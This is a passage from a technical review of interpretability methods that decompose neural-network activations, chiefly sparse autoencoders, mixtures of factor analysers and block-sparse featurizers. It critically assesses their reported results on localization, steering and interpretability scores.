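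Bhalla and colleagues argue that an SAE can break up local geometry, which they call shattering. Suppose the activations near a point vary in m dimensions and the SAE may use only K atoms for each activation. They argue that if K is no greater than m, the SAE can keep its error low only by switching to different atoms for nearby points. This follows when K is smaller than m, because a fixed set of K atoms spans at most K dimensions. When K equals m, switching is not always necessary. For example, a ray from the origin has one dimension, and one atom covers it.

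It is unclear how often the condition holds in practice. Zaher and colleagues estimated that the dimension in Gemma models is about 15 to 26. If so, the many SAEs that allow 50 or more active atoms allow more than enough. But such estimates tend to be low, and the dimension late in a long text may be higher than the average.

As an alternative, Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new:

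$$x_t \approx D\,z_{\text{predicted},t} + D\,z_{\text{new},t}$$

An attention layer computes the first code from earlier tokens, and that code may use many atoms. The second code is sparse, as in an ordinary SAE. On web text from the same model, the new method and the best standard SAE had the same normalised error, 0.139.

The predicted part captured slow changes that the standard SAEs largely missed. In short stories, its codes were more similar within an event than across events, while SAE codes grouped tokens mainly by the words themselves. Another test used a random walk on a small network of words, which the model could learn only from the prompt. A two-dimensional plot of the predicted codes recovered the network's shape, while the SAE codes recovered it only in part. There is less evidence that the model uses these codes. When Lubana and colleagues replaced one word's code with another's,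 the model's next predictions changed as the network implied for four of the nine words.

Both parts use the same dictionary matrix D, so Lubana and colleagues' method responds to statistics that change along a text by changing how it chooses and combines atoms. A changing dimension does not require new atoms at each position, but it also does not show that the existing atoms keep their meaning. That meaning can change as a conversation goes on, as Lampinen and colleagues found for a probe of factual truth.

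## Dictionaries built from local pieces

A standard SAE selects its atoms individually, so researchers must work out afterwards which ones belong together. Several newer methods build the grouping into the dictionary. Some divide the embedding space into regions and give each region its own directions, while others group atoms that switch on and off together. Most still use a fixed list of directions but restrict which ones can be combined.

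### Mixtures of factor analysers

Factor analysis is a relative of PCA that models noise explicitly. It assumes that a few hidden factors z produce each vector, plus independent noise in every coordinate. A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) uses one such model per region, so a vector in region k has the form

$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\varepsilon$$

Here μ_k is the region's centre, the R columns of W_k are its local directions, and z gives the distance along each direction. Each region is a Gaussian cloud around μ_k with covariance C_k = W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances.

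An MFA processes a vector x in two steps. It first calculates the probability that x came from each region:

$$R_k(x)=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_k,C_k)}{\sum_i\pi_i\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_i,C_i)}$$

where π_k is the share of all vectors that belong to region k. These probabilities, the responsibilities, take account of each cloud's shape, so the most probable region is not always the one with the nearest centre. The MFA then estimates the local coordinates:

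$$\hat z_k=(I+W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}W_k)^{-1}W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}(x-\mu_k)$$

This is a regression of the offset from the centre on the local directions, with a pull towards zero.

For example, eight regions could divide the circular year into stretches of about 46 days. Suppose each region's centre is the average of its dates, and its one local direction is the tangent at the middle of the stretch. Every date then lies close to its region's line, at a distance of no more than about 5% of the circle's radius. The region gives the approximate date, and the local coordinate refines it.

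### Regions in two language models

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) trained 12 MFAs on activations from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each MFA had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten local directions per region, and was trained on 100 million activations. They set the initial centres with K-means, a standard clustering method, then used gradient descent to adjust all the parameters together to make the training vectors as probable as possible.

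Some regions are broad, such as one in Llama that covers film and television genres. Moving an activation towards this region's centre makes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely, while moving it along the region's local directions favours narrower groups of words, about fantasy, television or detective stories. Other regions are narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose local directions separate sports leagues from government committees. As the number of regions increased, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 regions.

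The local directions describe only part of the variation within regions. Shafran and colleagues compared each MFA with K-means, which replaces every vector with the nearest centre. The squared error of K-means was 1.3 to 1.5 times that of the MFA, so the ten local directions removed only about a quarter to a third of the error that centres leave. The remaining error could be noise or structure in further directions.

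The comparison with public SAEs is mixed. With 32,000 regions, the MFA had a higher error than the SAE at two of the four layers (for example, 0.800 against 0.592 at layer 6 of Gemma) and a lower error at the other two. The comparison at layer 8 of Llama, where the MFA did better, is doubtful because K-means also beat the SAE there by a wide margin. This suggests a problem with that SAE or with how the researchers applied it.

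### Localization

A localization benchmark tests whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information. Researchers replace that part with its value from another prompt and check whether the model's answer changes as intended. Shafran and colleagues used four tasks. Three come from the RAVEL benchmark and concern the continent, country or language associated with an entity such as a city. The fourth, MCQA, concerns the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

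PCA, SAEs and MFAs each learned a dictionary without labels, and a supervised procedure then selected the useful components. The table also includes two fully supervised methods. One applies the same selection procedure to raw coordinates, and the other, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the relevant directions from labelled examples.

| Accuracy (%) | PCA | SAE | MFA | Raw coordinates | DAS |
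|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
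| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat the SAE every time, but the comparison favours the MFA. Instead of using the large MFAs described above, Shafran and colleagues trained small ones, with 25 to 250 regions, on the benchmark's own training data and reported the best of several settings. The SAEs were trained on general text. An SAE trained on the same task data would be a fairer comparison.

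In Gemma, keeping only the regions' centres left the RAVEL scores almost unchanged, at 86%, 64% and 59%, but cut the MCQA score from 80% to 39%. Shafran and colleagues conclude that a vector's region is enough to determine an entity's continent, while an answer's position depends on variation within regions.

They also replaced the mixture with a single factor analysis of the same rank, which uses one short list of global directions. It matched the MFA on RAVEL but reached only 35% on MCQA in both models. So the RAVEL tasks did not require a local model, at least on this narrow set of prompts.

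On MCQA, a long global list of directions can apparently do about as well as many short local ones. PCA, which is global, scored 77.9% on Gemma and 74.3% on Llama, where it beat the MFA. The single factor analysis is also global, but it probably failed because it had only 25 or 50 directions. Shafran and colleagues instead take the MCQA result as support for locality in more complex tasks.

### Steering

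To steer with an MFA, Shafran and colleagues move an activation part of the way towards a region's centre:

$$x\;\longrightarrow\;(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\mu_k$$

Moving an activation four-fifths of the way to a mid-March centre gives a vector that points within about 15 days of mid-March, whatever the starting date, but it also removes four-fifths of everything else in the activation. SAE steering usually adds a multiple of an atom instead. Because the dates lie on a circle, the added atom can cancel the date already there.

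The researchers steered towards 250 randomly chosen centres or atoms at each layer, starting from the prompt "I think that". A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it matched the intended concept, and the researchers combined the two ratings with a harmonic mean. The MFA's median score was roughly double the SAE's in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although the MFA did not do better at every layer. Its texts matched the concept better but were usually less fluent. At layer 18 of Gemma, fluency averaged 0.86 for the largest MFA and 1.00 for the SAE. Plain prompting and a supervised steering method outperformed both the MFA and the SAE.

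Part of the advantage comes from moving activations towards a centre instead of adding the same vector everywhere. In a separate test on 100 centres and atoms at layer 18 of Gemma, moving activations towards MFA centres gave a mean score of 0.24, while adding the centres like SAE atoms gave only 0.12. SAE atoms scored 0.195 with addition and 0.177 with movement towards the atom.

### Two standards of interpretability

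Shafran and colleagues also report that MFA decompositions are far more interpretable, with a score of 0.96 against 0.29 for SAEs. They write each activation as a sum of parts v_i and calculate

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{interpretable}}\lVert v_i\rVert}{\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

An MFA has only two parts, the centre and the local offset W_kẑ_k. An SAE has one part for each active atom.

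The two methods were tested differently. For an SAE atom, a language model judged whether an existing description of the atom was relevant to the word in its context. For the MFA's local offset, graduate students examined the ten nearest and ten farthest activations in the region's local coordinates. The offset counted as interpretable if the original activation and its nearest neighbours shared a concept that was absent or much weaker in the farthest ten.

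The second test is probably easier. Nearby activations in a language model usually have something in common, and the judge can name the shared concept after seeing them, whereas an SAE description has to fit an example that its writer never saw. Combining the offset's ten directions into one part also means that no single direction has to be meaningful by itself, whereas each SAE atom does.

The formula adds to the difference because it gives longer parts more weight. If a centre is twice as long as the offset, an interpretable centre gives a score of 0.67 even when the offset is uninterpretable. This weighting and the small sample of 50 activations per method make the scores weak evidence about how much better people understand MFAs. A fairer test would apply the neighbour comparison to SAE codes, or check whether a description written in advance predicts where a new activation falls within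 its region.

### One matrix for all the regions

An MFA seems to be the opposite of a global dictionary, but Shafran and colleagues show that its reconstruction is a single matrix multiplication:

$$x\approx A\,b(x),\qquad A=[\,\mu_1\;|\;W_1\;|\;\cdots\;|\;\mu_K\;|\;W_K\,]$$

The matrix A contains every centre and every local direction, and it is the same for all inputs. The code b(x) contains the responsibility R_k(x) for each centre and the products R_k(x)ẑ_k(x) for the local directions. With 32,000 regions and ten directions per region, A has 352,000 columns. If one region receives all the probability, only 11 columns have non-zero weights.

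An MFA is therefore also one long dictionary with a sparse code, but it computes that code differently from an SAE. It always uses a region's 11 entries together, so an MFA that assigns each vector to a single region has 32,000 possible combinations. Choosing any 11 of the 352,000 entries would allow more than 10⁵³. The chosen centre has a weight of 1, and the weights on the local directions can be negative. An MFA selects the region by comparing probabilities that depend on squares and products of the coordinates, while a standard SAE uses a linear encoder.

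This weakens the contrast between local and global dictionaries, since one fixed matrix stores the directions for every region. The two still differ in meaning, because a label for a local direction only has to be accurate inside one region, whereas a label for an SAE atom has to be accurate wherever that atom is active. This difference is one of degree, since an SAE atom that covers one patch of a manifold also has a local meaning.

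Local directions in different regions may also be copies of one another. If "wetter" had the same direction in 100 regions, an MFA could store it 100 times without linking the copies. A researcher could check for this by applying PCA to all the local directions together. If a few dozen components spanned most of them, a small global basis would describe the local variation.

Local directions may also work outside their own regions. In qualitative examples from Shafran and colleagues, moving an activation along a region's direction often promoted the same narrow topic even when the activation started outside that region. They do not measure how often this happens.

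### Block-sparse featurizers

Like the landmarks in the discussion of additive mixtures, an MFA needs a separate region for each combination of concepts, because it assumes that each vector comes from one region.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose block-sparse featurizers, which keep the groups but allow several to be active at once. The dictionary consists of G blocks with b directions each. For every block g, the encoder produces b numbers z_g, which may be positive or negative. The featurizer keeps the k blocks with the largest lengths ‖z_g‖ and adds up their contributions:

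$$\hat x=\sum_{g\in S}z_gD_g,\qquad |S|=k$$

where the rows of D_g are the block's directions. The length of z_g indicates how strongly a concept is present, and its direction indicates which version of the concept it is. For the circular year, one block with two directions is enough. Its code has length 1 on every date, and the angle gives the date.

When blocks are selected by length, rotating the axes inside a block changes neither the selection nor the reconstruction. The block therefore represents a subspace, and its individual axes need not mean anything. Fel and colleagues test three versions of this idea. One learns the encoder and decoder freely, one requires perpendicular directions within each block, and one shrinks weak blocks to zero instead of keeping a fixed number.

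They first tried the method on artificial data made from 128 known shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the others included circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes. Together the shapes need about 238 dimensions, so their subspaces must overlap.

A single block explained 93–97% of the variance in a shape's contribution, on average, compared with 53% for a matching group of SAE atoms. The MFA explained only 38%, because it had to treat each sum as a single region. When Fel and colleagues kept the MFA's learned subspaces but added several of them together, the figure rose to 88%. The subspaces were therefore mostly sound, and the restriction to one region caused most of the failure. However, the data exactly fit the assumptions behind block-sparse featurizers, so this experiment cannot show that real activations have the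 same structure.

The experiments on real data used DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, and measured description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. Grouping directions into blocks saves bits because the code only has to specify which blocks are active. Specifying 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has four directions, specifying the same 64 directions individually takes about 664 bits. Larger blocks leave a smaller error but require more coordinates.

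In the version with perpendicular directions, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. In the version with a free encoder and decoder, the best size was one to three, so in some settings an ordinary SAE, which has one direction per block, was just as good. Fel and colleagues caution that the minima in description length are shallow and that no single block size is reliably best.

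They also measured how many directions each block uses. The average stable rank, a measure dominated by the strongest directions, levelled off near three even when blocks had 16 directions available. Fel, Kowal and Byun's summary of the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, concludes that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions. But the effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions, was about ten for blocks of 16 in two of the three versions, so the estimated number of dimensions depends on whether those weaker directions matter.

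### Blocks that cover a whole concept

InceptionV1, an older image classifier, gives a clearer example of how one block can replace many local atoms. Earlier researchers found neurons and SAE atoms that each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles. Fel and colleagues found one block that responds at every angle. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traces a closed loop. They split this loop into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn, and the first three account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

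Each wave needs two dimensions, so the loop spans at least six, although its position depends only on the angle. Its tangent turns through all of these dimensions, but one fixed block represents the whole loop without a separate atom for each stretch. In a control with one wave plus matched noise, the second and third waves each accounted for only about 0.04% of the variance, so the extra waves are unlikely to be an artefact of the analysis.

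Two blocks in DINOv3 suggest that the same part of the dictionary can also represent a concept across different objects. The researchers rendered 12 three-dimensional models while moving an artificial sun. For all 12, one block tracked the amount of light on the object and another tracked the amount of shadow. The researchers picked these blocks because they tracked the lighting, so a test on new objects and photographs would be more convincing.

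Fel and colleagues also used blocks to steer SDXL, an image generator. Moving within one block changed the shape of a pretzel, and moving within others changed hats or cups of coffee. These are examples rather than a measured success rate. The researchers still had to follow the curved cloud of real activations inside each block.

Fel and colleagues expect the method to be a poor match for language or video if applied directly, because representations there can be hierarchical or change over time. None of their experiments used satellite embeddings.

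### Boundaries, dimensions and parameters

A smooth surface has no natural boundaries between regions. On the circular year, an MFA might put 31 March in one region and 1 April in the next. The two vectors are almost identical, but the local coordinate jumps from the end of one line to the start of another. Responsibilities can soften the jump by mixing the two regions, but then a region's label applies only partly.

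The regions also depend on how training starts. In a comparison by Shafran and colleagues, the average distance between centres after training was 108 with K-means initialisation, 144 when the centres started at random data points, and 72 when they started at random positions. An MFA may also assign a vector unlike the training data to the nearest region even if none fits. For a monitoring tool, a high reconstruction error would be a useful warning that the region's label may not apply.

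Giving every region ten directions is another simplification. A region that varies in three directions has seven spare ones that can fit noise, and a region that varies in 20 loses half of them. Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, address this with a mixture of experts, a model in which a small network weights the outputs of several specialised parts. Their seven experts are sparse dictionaries of 32 atoms each, with limits of 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 active atoms. The network could give more weight to experts with few active atoms for embeddings from simple regions, and to experts with many for embeddings from complex regions.

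Li and Sarwate trained this model on final-layer embeddings of 3,000 texts, 500 from each of six collections of reviews, tweets and news, and sorted the texts into five strata. The number of principal components needed to explain 75% of the variance ranged from 2 to 16 across strata in Llama-3.2-1B, and from 5 to 15 in RoBERTa. They interpret this variation as support for a stratified space.

The evidence for that is weak. The number of strata was fixed at five in advance, so the method would also divide a single smooth manifold into five groups. The choice of experts does not clearly follow the dimension either. Relying equally on all seven experts would give an average limit of 20 active atoms, and the averages for RoBERTa's five strata were all between 19.5 and 20.7. In Llama, the stratum with only two main components had an average of 18.4, close to the 18.6 for a stratum with 16. The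 network may have made little use of the experts' different limits.

In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use one autoencoder whose active dimensions change with each input, rather than separate experts. They prove that, for data on certain unions of manifolds, the best solution recovers the underlying structure, even when the manifolds have different dimensions. But because their decoder can be nonlinear, an active dimension does not necessarily correspond to a fixed direction in the embedding space.

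Local models also need many parameters. In Llama, where activations have 4,096 coordinates, an MFA with 32,000 regions stores about 1.4 billion numbers for a single layer. Each region has roughly 45,000 numbers to fit and, on average, about 3,100 of the 100 million training vectors to fit them with. By the classical formula for PC1, the variance along a direction in such a region would have to exceed about 2.1 times the background variance for the estimated direction to be related to the true one. Adding regions makes each one smaller but leaves less data for estimating its directions.

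Even well-estimated local directions may not be the ones a model uses. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) found that two directions hold 90% of the variance in GPT-2's final layer but contribute almost nothing to its predictions. Small steps along the eight directions of greatest variance changed the output less than steps of the same length in random directions (0.12 against 0.56 on a standard measure of difference between predictions). Quemy studied global directions, so local ones might do better, but a method that models only where activations lie cannot show whether they do.

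### Matching meanings between regions

A concept may extend over many regions. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from their 8,000-region MFAs and asked a language model whether each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one neighbour did for 61% of the regions, and all three did for 20%. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise belong to a larger neighbourhood about emotions. A user who wants to monitor emotion in general has to find and combine all the relevant regions.

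The local directions are harder to match, because the axes inside a region are as arbitrary as those from local PCA and need the same kind of alignment.

Local tangent space regression, the method of He and colleagues, uses named variables to match the local pieces. At each point, it uses sparse linear regression in the tangent space to find a few variables that explain the local variation. For AlphaEarth, the candidates could include elevation, rainfall and vegetation. "Elevation" refers to the same measured quantity everywhere, even though the directions may change from place to place.

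Separate regressions at neighbouring points can give different answers because of noise, so He and colleagues smooth them with Tikhonov denoising. In its usual form, this method replaces the original estimates v_i with new ones u_i that minimise

$$\sum_i\lVert u_i-v_i\rVert^2+\tau\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\lVert u_i-O_{ij}u_j\rVert^2$$

The first term keeps each estimate close to the original. The second penalises differences between neighbours after the matrix O_ij has aligned their axes, and τ sets the amount of smoothing. The explanations can then change gradually instead of jumping at the border between two regions. Too much smoothing would blur a real border, such as a coastline.

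Zhang and colleagues' TSLasso looks for one small set of functions that works across almost the whole manifold, while local tangent space regression can select different variables in different places. According to He and colleagues, it gave meaningful explanations for synthetic data, rotated images of handwritten digits and two datasets of gene activity in single cells. Like TSLasso, it can only choose from a list that someone supplies.
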